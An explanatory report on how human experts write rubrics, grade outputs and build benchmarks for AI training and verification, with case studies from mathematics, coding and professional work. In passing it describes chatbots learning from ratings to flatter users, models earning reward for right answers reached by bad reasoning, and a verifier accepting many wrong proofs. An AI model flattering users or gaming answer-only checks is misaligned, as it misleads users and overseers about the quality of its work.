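# Human expert evaluation in AI training and verification: who does it, what it costs and where the money goes

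## What do human experts do when an AI model is trained and checked?

In human expert evaluation, a person with professional or advanced academic knowledge of a subject judges an AI system's output in that subject. For example, a physician might grade medical advice, a tax lawyer might grade a memo on a merger, and a programmer might grade code. AI companies buy these evaluations in bulk, many of them from data vendors that recruit the experts. The experts are usually contractors paid by the hour or by the task. Mercor, one of the larger vendors, says that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week (Dzieza, 2026, *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine). Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

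The demand for experts comes from the way companies build language models. A model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. It can then continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions usefully. In the later stages, called post-training, companies use examples, comparisons and rewards to shape how the model behaves. Experts supply much of this material and help test the resulting model.

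### What the experts supply

Experts contribute most directly by writing the replies a good assistant would give. Training then makes the model more likely to produce similar replies. OpenAI described this approach in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 labellers, whom OpenAI found through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote demonstrations for 13,000 prompts, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). Some contractors now also write out every step they took to reach the answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, so that the model can learn to imitate the reasoning as well as the answer.

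In a preference comparison, a person reads two or more outputs and says which is better, which is usually quicker than writing one. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and uses its predictions as the reward when training the chatbot. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its weakness is that the choices don't include reasons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the scores from such reward models tend to depend too much on a reply's length, its formatting and the raters' biases, and that the models need many comparisons. A chatbot can learn to tell users that they have made an excellent point long before it learns to check facts, as Dzieza and Hayden Field observed in *Feeding the machine* (December 2025).

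A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points, that a person or a program uses to grade an output. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, Mercor's chief executive, compared writing a rubric to an English professor writing a marking scheme. He said a poet might write a rubric for the poems a model produces, along with an example of a desirable response.

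Commercial rubrics are mostly secret, but *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a public set of 1,100 legal and financial tasks with rubrics that professionals wrote, and its rules give a fair idea of what makes a rubric usable. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria. Every criterion must be a true-or-false statement about one thing and must contain all the information a grader needs. The expert first gives the criterion one of six levels of severity, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then picks a weight within that level's band on a scale from −10 to +10. Negative weights are for things a good answer would leave out, such as a discussion of Section 355 of the US tax code when it has no bearing on the question.

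Experts also devise tasks for training environments, which are simulated workspaces where a model learns by trial and error. Each task has an instruction and a grader. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people who build or buy these environments. Their examples include a copy of Excel, where the model has to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, where it has to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies. The grader may be an automatic check, which is a program that tests whether an output passes, such as a unit test for code or a proof checker for mathematics. Or it may be a model judge, which is an AI model that grades another model's output, typically against a rubric.

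Engineers can build the imitation spreadsheet, but deciding which tasks are worth setting and what counts as completing them takes someone who knows the job. One founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and skill at prompting matter more for this than a background in machine learning. Some projects simulate a whole company to make the tasks more realistic. In what Mercor calls world-building, a group of bankers, lawyers or consultants plays the staff of an invented company, with its own email and calendars, and produces a hundred or more documents. Dzieza gives the example of a mining company considering a move into data centres. A different team then sets tasks inside that world, looking for ones the model fails, and writes the rubrics and ideal answers for them.

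### Training, measuring and verifying

A lawyer who can tell a sound brief from a weak one can use that judgement to help change a model through training or to help measure how good a finished model is. For measurement, the lawyer helps write a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks whose scores go to the people deciding whether to release the model, buy it or train it further. *PRBench* is one example. Mercor also sought an expert for measurement work in a job listing, AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, to design and review tests for AI models on real data from mineral exploration.

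Most occupations have few such tests. In Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, only 208 of 923 occupations include a task with at least five benchmark prompts. Mercor, a vendor with some interest in finding gaps, chose the 29 benchmarks included in the count. Training seems to be a larger business than benchmarks. An employee of a company that builds training environments guessed that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

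The same expert work can be used for both training and checking. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, consists of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the conversations for testing and drew on the rest for training. The separation matters because a model trained on the test questions will get a misleadingly high score. Akyürek and colleagues kept a set of tasks private to help detect such leaks.

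Verification is checking whether a particular output is correct and does what was asked, before someone relies on it. It need not improve any model, and it often happens outside AI companies. Marit Moe-Pryce, the managing editor of the journal *Security Dialogue*, told Dzieza in a May 2026 article that a paper had passed at least ten editors and two rounds of peer review before she noticed a citation to a work that did not exist. She then found several more. Her work protected one journal from one paper, whereas Foody argues for hiring fine poets because they teach the model something once and it can then apply the lesson for billions of users.

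### One item, from request to reward

Dzieza's feature describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who worked on a Mercor project where hundreds of people were doing the same job. Each wrote a request that someone might put to a chatbot, the chatbot's ideal reply, and a detailed checklist of the criteria that made the reply ideal. A set of all three took several hours to write and then went to other workers for review. Katya never learned what the work was for or which company was buying it, since managers spoke only of "the client".

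OpenAI's published medical rubrics are examples of finished checklists. For a question about an unresponsive neighbour, a reply earns points for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and there are 16 further criteria. Writing the ideal reply first presumably helps the checklist's author, who can go through it line by line and consider what would be lost without each line.

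*PRBench* shows the reviewer's job most clearly because its procedure is public. A second expert in the field read and edited the item and sent comments back to the author. An automated check tested whether the criteria followed the rules on wording. At the end of data collection, an independent expert marked each criterion in the rubric "agree" or "disagree".

Once an item is in the AI company's hands, the checklist has to become a number, because reinforcement learning works by raising a numerical reward. Gunjal and colleagues describe one way to do it. The model in training answers the request, and a model judge takes the criteria one at a time, returning 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer has earned:

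$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is the judge's verdict on it. In the experiments, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall, such as misinformation, had a weight of 0.9. For a rubric with one criterion of each type, an answer that omits only the optional detail scores 2.6 out of 2.9, or about 0.90. An answer that includes everything but falls into the pitfall scores 2.0 out of 2.9, or about 0.69.

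A score of 0.90 means little by itself, because the training algorithm works by comparing scores. In these experiments the model produced 16 answers to every request, and the algorithm adjusted the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. If all 16 had received the same score, the algorithm would have had nothing to learn from. This is why AI companies often want experts to supply only requests that their current model gets wrong, which vendors call "stumpers". A request that the model can never satisfy is no use either, and several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One of them said that once the model succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, the company might discard the task and move on to harder ones.

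Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked somewhat better than the weighted sum, but the marks were harder to explain. A fixed list of general criteria used for every request did worse than rubrics written for individual requests, because it missed what mattered in each one. Language models wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers, so the results are better evidence for the use of rubrics than for the value of experts' time.

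Still, writing a separate rubric for every request takes a lot of work. Rubric writers told Dzieza and Field that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on a single one, and people in the data industry said that AI companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for one training run. If each rubric took ten hours, 500 people would need a year of full-time work to write 100,000.

The orders also come in bursts. For example, a company finds that its model is weak at chemistry, and a vendor finds chemists, who work until they have completed a batch. The vendor and the chemists then wait while the company checks how the batch affects the model. The company may then order more of the same work, ask only for organic chemists, or move on to biology.

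### From labelling pictures to grading briefs

At first, almost anyone could do this work. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that opened in 2005, thousands of people earned pennies labeling pictures as dogs or cats. The development of self-driving cars brought in companies such as Scale AI, whose workers drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones in images.

ChatGPT, released in late 2022, changed what buyers of training data needed. Contractors had contributed much to its fluency by writing sample replies and rating the chatbot's own. As the replies improved, they became harder to rate. Judging medical advice, for example, takes medical training, so recruiters began to look for professional skills. Nieman Lab describes how Outlier, a training-data company, approached a journalism graduate with no experience of data work for a role as a "writing expert"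 because of her writing, research and fact-checking skills.

By around the beginning of 2025, according to Dzieza, people in the industry worried that progress was levelling off. Training on ratings had produced chatbots that were very good at sounding clever but still too unreliable to be of much use. Programming was the exception, because a program can compile code, run it and compare the result with the expected one. A model can therefore attempt a problem thousands of times and have every attempt checked without a person reading it. Mathematics problems with a known answer can be checked automatically too. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which learned largely in this way, became markedly better at both.

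In terms of the formula above, an automatic check is a rubric with one criterion, a weight of 1 and a program in place of the judge. The method needs a right answer to check against, and a legal brief or a piece of advertising copy has no such answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes this dependence on a right answer as fundamental. AI companies responded by paying professionals to write criteria detailed enough to use in place of a right answer. They also kept buying the older kinds of data. Edwin Chen, founder of the vendor Surge AI, regards the old and new forms as almost complementary.

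Experts are in demand even in fields where work can be checked automatically. Vendors told Dzieza and Field in late 2025 that software engineering was the field in most demand, ahead of finance and consulting. One reason is that someone has to write realistic tasks, since competition problems are tidier and more self-contained than an engineer's daily work. Another is that tests don't capture all differences in quality. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a programming task will pass, but some make much better design decisions than others. In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a check on the answer alone will reward it. Work covered in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) uses rubrics to penalise bad reasoning steps. In one study, combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended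 questions did better than either alone.

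## Which qualities of an output need a human judge?

A computer can check in seconds whether a change to a program passes the tests, but judging whether the change suits the rest of the code takes someone who knows the program. Whether it will cause trouble in two years may not be clear until then. The table sorts some questions about an AI system's output by what it takes to answer them.

| What settles it | In programming | In mathematics |
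|---|---|---|
| An automatic check | Does the code pass its tests? | Does each step of a formal proof follow from the earlier ones? |
| A known answer | Does the report show the same total as the accounts? | Does the result match the answer key? |
| A rubric | Does the fix cover every copy of the bug? | Does the written proof justify its hardest step? |
| Informed judgement alone | Does the design suit the rest of the program? | Is the theorem worth proving? |
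| Later results | Is the code still easy to change in two years? | Do other mathematicians use the idea? |

Questions lower in the table generally take longer to answer, and the answers depend more on who is asked. But a question can move up the table. For example, the maintainers of an open-source project might keep rejecting fixes that repair one copy of a bug but leave another. They can put the requirement in a rubric or write a test for the second copy, and a machine can then apply their judgement repeatedly. However, the test will cover only the cases they thought of.

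Most of what people want from an output is correctness, relevance, novelty and taste, and none of these always belongs in the same place in the table.

Programs are good at checking whether an output is correct, meaning that what it states is true and what it builds works, provided the output is in a form they can process. Most mathematical proofs aren't, because mathematicians write them in ordinary language and leave out steps they expect the reader to fill in. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind system wrote a proof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős and justified one deduction by citing "standard comparison theorems". According to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), four of the five mathematicians who graded the proof accepted this justification, and the fifth thought it wasn't rigorous enough. The graders still disagreed after discussing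 it, so the team published a proof from a different run.

Relevance means answering the question the asker had in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained how far to trust such code in a blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who saw checked code next to the paper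 could easily suppose that it did.

Novelty depends on whom a result is new to and which literature it is compared with. In 1947, decades before Erdős posed one of his conjectures, Marshall Hall published in passing an example that disproves it. A mathematician who found the same example today would have a result that was new to most people working on the problem but already in the literature. Many claims of novelty in this area rest on a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists Erdős's problems. "Open" on that list roughly means that at least one professional has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke identify solutions that had already been published for ten problems the list had not marked as solved.

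Taste covers whether an output is worth having and whether it is well made. One example is the proposal to translate all of mathematics into a language like Lean. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to the idea but fear that a rushed job would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources. The computer could accept every proof in both a rushed version and a careful one. But other people have to build on the library's definitions, and a correct definition can still be awkward to use.

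### Two hundred answers to Erdős problems

The disputed proof came from a larger trial, which shows how many answers remain after each of these questions. Over one week in December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's list. Aletheia includes a verifier that checks proofs written in ordinary language, and it passed 212 answers as possibly correct. A first group of mathematicians, mostly from outside the relevant specialities, cut these to 27, which specialists then examined closely. They consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new.

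Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. The mathematicians found 137 of the other 200 fundamentally wrong, even though the AI verifier had accepted them all. The remaining 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them solved the problem under an interpretation that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial.

That left 13, nine of which already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had found the published solution in five of those cases. In the other four, it had produced its own solution, and people later found an earlier one. The last four of the 13 appeared to be new, though two of them solved only one part of a multi-part problem.

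The team partly caused the 50 misreadings by not giving Aletheia the conventions set out on Bloom's site. Aletheia often took a technical term such as "completeness" in a valid sense other than the intended one, and a fuller prompt would presumably have prevented many of these misreadings. The error with Problem 75 was harder to prevent. The website had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, and Aletheia solved it correctly, but Erdős had misstated his own question in that paper. The team learned this only by asking outside experts.

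Checking for novelty and for the intended meaning took longer than checking the proofs. At one point the team counted nine new solutions rather than four. The number fell as people found earlier publications, and kept falling after the team showed the work to outside experts and then to the public. Feng and colleagues say that none of these reductions came from a mistake in the mathematics, so formal proofs would not have prevented them. One problem, number 397, turned out to be a variant of a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists it among several "open" problems that AI solved but someone had already solved. A model may also reproduce an old solution from its training data without attribution, a danger that Feng and colleagues call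 "subconscious plagiarism".

The experts thought that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. One of the four, the solution to problem 1051, did lead to a research paper after mathematicians and AI systems generalised it together.

Models have become much better at proving theorems since December 2025, so the share of wrong answers would probably be lower today. Better proving does not by itself help with interpreting a badly worded question or finding a result in a forgotten paper. But models can help search the literature too, as Aletheia's five finds and GPT-5's ten show. The sample is also unusual, because problems that stay open on a website for lack of attention are the kind that may already have an old solution.

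### The Riemann hypothesis

No one needed to ask whether the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving. It dates from 1859 and states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, has real part ½. The function's zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. There was no conventional paper. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written.

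The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They used four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier for AI-written proofs, and machines could answer three of them:

- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors. The log kept by Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 separate modules.
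- Does the code prove the statement in question? Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and found them identical.
- Is every step valid? Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and one of them got through the whole of it in about 28 minutes.

Someone who knows both number theory and Lean has to read the statement in Mathlib to check that it really is the Riemann hypothesis. Such people had already done so. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before there was a proof. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that because Mathlib's definition was older than the proof, Alpöge could not have worded the statement to suit what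 he was able to prove.

The release also covers a generalisation to a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, and here it supplies its own formal statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In outline, the claim about one of these functions, $L(s,\chi)$, is:

$$L(s,\chi) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ 0 < \operatorname{Re}(s) < 1 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

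If the first "<" were "≤", the claim would be false, because some of these functions have zeros where the real part of $s$ is exactly 0. That mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the false version. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If it covered only the zeros below a certain height, for example, the checkers would still accept a proof of it, and only a reader would notice that most of the hypothesis was missing.

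People also still had to understand the proof. KIberblick reported on 22 November that nobody understood it yet, and three days later Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) said it lacked a complete human explanation.

How much the lack of an explanation matters depends on what people want from mathematics. For Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, consistency and reliability are what count, and a proof that has passed so many checkers already meets most of that standard. It is much less useful to a number theorist who hopes to apply its ideas to another problem. A model may well write the explanation eventually, but readers will have to say whether they understand it.

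### Code that passes the tests

Programming has had automatic checks for much longer than mathematics, and most code that AI agents write goes through them first. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects in which a program runs tests on each proposed fix. To find out how much the tests miss, the evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three of these projects review 296 AI-written fixes for *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, which maintainers "merge" when they accept it.) The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

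The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes written by people, all of which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore scaled the results so that an acceptance rate of 68 per cent scored 100 and a rate of 34 per cent scored 50. Even on this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half the AI-written fixes that passed the tests.

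Some of the faults were plain errors that the tests had missed, rather than matters of taste, because some fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR's comparison disadvantages the agents by giving each a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and try again. But it also favours them, because the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the complaints. The gap in scores is well supported, but METR's finding that the maintainers' scores also rose more slowly over time is weak, because it largely disappears if one counts only the models that were the best available at the time.

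Tests can also fail a solution that works. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that the tests in a pull request may be too strict for other valid solutions, because their author wrote them to check one particular change.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to include the maintainers' judgement in the grading. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They wrote rubrics for what they would merge. A solution that fails a "blocking" criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the rubric items.

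Many of FrontierCode's criteria concern things that the request doesn't mention. For example, the request may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough agent should look for it and fix both. Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which specifies exactly what the agent has to do. It must replace part of a software library with code that runs at least 5,000 times faster.

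At the release, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 and Grok 4.7 with 28.6. Kimi K3 was last of the eight models Cognition listed, with 17.7. The same models had been much closer together on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, where Opus scored 54.6 per cent and Kimi 44.2. The new tasks differ in several ways, including their size, so the whole difference can't be attributed to unstated requirements.

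A change can earn part of the marks, so these scores are not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. They also come from a company that sells a coding agent, although Cognition's own model, SWE-2, scored only 23.9 per cent. In 80 per cent of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because closer review often found subtle faults. As in METR's study, the standard maintainers apply when they accept a change is lower and less consistent than the one they would apply after a long look.

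### Can a model learn taste?

Some people think that judgements of taste will always have to come from humans. Similarly, Feng and colleagues hold that only expert mathematicians can accurately judge a result's significance, even when a machine can show that the result is correct.

On this view, a theorem is worth having because it tells mathematicians something they want to know, and code is well made if the people who maintain it can work with it. If so, quality depends entirely on what these people want, and a model that gives the same verdicts is only reproducing their preferences. Preferences also change, and a model trained on old verdicts would keep applying the old standards. METR points out that maintainers' standards may shift as AI agents write and review more of the code. Maintainers also know things that may not appear in the code, such as which part of the program they plan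 to drop next year.

People who exercise taste are largely making predictions. Editors accept papers they expect other researchers to find useful, and software maintainers reject clumsy fixes they expect to cause trouble later. Citations, bug reports and rewritten code later show whether they were right. A model can train on these records, and researchers have begun to train models to predict research success. The model needs no preferences of its own to do this, just as a publisher's scout can be good at spotting thrillers that will sell without enjoying them.

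Some evidence suggests that models can learn parts of a maintainer's taste. METR found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which is what maintainers complain about once a fix works. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a model that the company made by training Kimi K3 further. SWE-2 scored 50.0 per cent on FrontierCode 1.1, against 44.2 for Kimi K3, and kept a lead of about six points on the harder FrontierCode 2.0. But it also gained four to six points on benchmarks that don't test for maintainers' preferences, so its gains on FrontierCode may only reflect better programming in general.

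*Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes an automated workflow that sets intermediate goals on the way to a theorem and revises them as it goes. Among other results, it proved a 2014 conjecture about random triangulations. On two of its three main problems, runs of the same infrastructure that weren't organised this way failed to reach the target, although those runs also differed in other ways. Choosing useful intermediate goals takes a kind of taste, but this kind is easier to learn because the choice can be judged by whether it helps prove the theorem, and people had already decided that the theorem was worth proving.

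The two arguments conflict less than they seem. The standard can come from what people want, as the first argument claims, and a model can still learn to apply it in most ordinary cases. The reply is weaker where later verdicts are slow or misleading. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers one of Erdős's problems, and the paper's authors seem not to have noticed. Anyone scoring that paper by its later success would have missed the remark for about forty years. Citations can mislead because they reflect fashion and famous names as well as merit.

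Rejected work also makes both human and model judgments harder to check. When a maintainer turns down a change, nobody finds out how well it would have worked over time, so the record of how changes turned out covers mostly those that someone liked at the time. A project that let a model reject changes would have to merge some of them anyway to learn whether the model was right.

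## How well do experts judge taste, novelty and relevance?

When it would take years to learn whether a judgement was right, the quickest check is to ask a second expert the same question. If the two disagree, one of them has made a mistake or the question has no single right answer. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because two people can be wrong in the same way. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that would make the same bad decisions because both choose papers by the number of references.

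The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. But graders who guess will sometimes agree too, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict. Suppose two graders choose between A and B on 100 items and agree on 71, and each picks A half the time. If they were guessing, they would both pick A on about 25 items and both pick B on about 25, so $p_e$ is 0.50:

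$$\kappa = \frac{0.71 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.42$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. For example, two reviewers who each reject nine papers in ten at random will agree on 82 per cent of them, but their kappa will be zero.

### Professional work

Experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of whether models can do the work of 44 occupations, including nursing and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The results below come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI published. Tasks might ask for a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and take a professional about seven hours on average.

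The graders work in the occupation that the task comes from. They see the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then rank the work and explain their ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes, compared with 404 minutes for a professional to do the task. OpenAI had each model attempt every task three times and had three graders assess each attempt. The graders could sometimes guess which model had produced the work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

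Two experts who graded the same work agreed 70.8 per cent of the time, and an automatic grader built on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7 per cent of the time. These figures include half credit, which OpenAI gave when one grader declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, less applicable to such scores. But two graders guessing at random, with the same probability of each verdict, would score at least 50 per cent, so correcting the experts' figure for chance would give about 0.42 at most.

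People often treat the agreement between experts as a ceiling for any automatic grader. Some arithmetic shows what kind of ceiling it is. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better, and that every expert picks it with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p \approx 0.82$$

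A grader that was always right would then agree with a single expert on 82 per cent of items, so a grader can score above 71 per cent but can't reach 100. It could score higher against the majority verdict of three experts, which would be right about 92 per cent of the time. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives a similar result for school essays, where agreement between two markers understates how well a program can match their average.

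The same errors move the models' scores closer to 50 per cent. On these assumptions, a model that actually did better than the professional on every task would win only 82 per cent of the comparisons, and one that did better on 60 per cent of the tasks would win about 56 per cent. Real graders don't all have the same error rate. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed more about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's, and they would presumably also agree more about a model that was far better.

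In the original tests, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of the time. The 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* gives roughly 74 per cent for the top model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5. Professionals may not do better on all of the other 15 per cent of tasks, since some of those losses will be errors by the graders. When OpenAI showed GPT-5's losses to a further group of experts, they judged the model's work better in 23 per cent of their ratings. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29 per cent of ratings were bad or worse.

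Errors by individual graders have many chances to cancel out in a model's average, which covers nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. They matter more when a company trains a model on single verdicts, or when a manager has only one report and one reviewer.

### Narrower questions

GDPval's experts give one overall verdict on everything from arithmetic to layout. Experts agree far more when the verdict is split into small questions of fact. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, human raters using pass-or-fail criteria agreed 99.8 per cent of the time, by a version of GDPval's agreement measure. Some of that agreement may be chance, since raters who pass nearly everything will mostly agree, but chance can't explain all of it unless almost every criterion got the same verdict.

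Narrowing the question helps less when the answer still calls for judgement, as it does with relevance. In a well-known set of 1,600 machine-written summaries, three experts scored each summary on several criteria, including consistency (whether its facts match the original article) and relevance (whether it picks out the important content). *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares each expert's scores with the median of the other two, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The average alpha was 0.749 for consistency and 0.416 for relevance, the lowest of all the criteria.

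An expert can check a summary's consistency by finding the matching sentence in the article. Judging relevance requires the expert to imagine a reader, and an investor and a local resident will want different things from a summary of an article about a factory closure.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

A research proposal gives an expert less to judge than a finished report does. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Forty-nine of them each wrote a proposal, and a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated proposals on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the prose wouldn't reveal their origin. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals blind, spending about half an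 hour on each review.

The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. Overall scores did not differ significantly (4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones). The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best, since most of the researchers had thought of theirs on the spot and, on average, they placed them at around the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas.

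Si and colleagues measured agreement by splitting the reviewers of each idea into two groups. They used one group's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other group's scores put those ideas on the same side. The two groups agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By the same measure, agreement at two leading machine-learning conferences was 66.0 per cent for full papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9 per cent for papers on language models at ICLR 2024.

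Reviewers who barely agreed could still produce a significant difference in novelty because each average came from more than 100 reviews, enough for individual quirks to mostly cancel out. Averaging would not remove a mistake that most reviewers shared, and the follow-up study strongly suggests that they shared one.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas to researchers who agreed to carry them out. Forty-three finished, 24 with an AI idea and 19 with a human one, after an average of 103 hours' work. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each handed in code and a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

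| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended up ahead on each, but with only 43 projects, that lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study is therefore good evidence that the first reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

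Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that a successful experiment would make a solid paper. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. Changes to the experiments explain only a little of the drop. The researchers replaced the human raters planned in six AI ideas with automatic scoring to save time and money, but the result holds without those six.

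The AI ideas lost a full point for novelty, even though the methods were as new as before. The way reviewers use the scale may explain the drop. In the first study, scores for novelty and excitement were correlated (0.72), so perhaps reviewers gave some credit for novelty to ideas that merely sounded promising. They may also have recognised earlier work more easily once they had a full paper to read.

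All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so newer models' ideas might hold up better. But it would still be hard to judge a plan without its results. Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI proposals rated most exciting tended, if anything, to become the less exciting papers.

### The same paper before two committees

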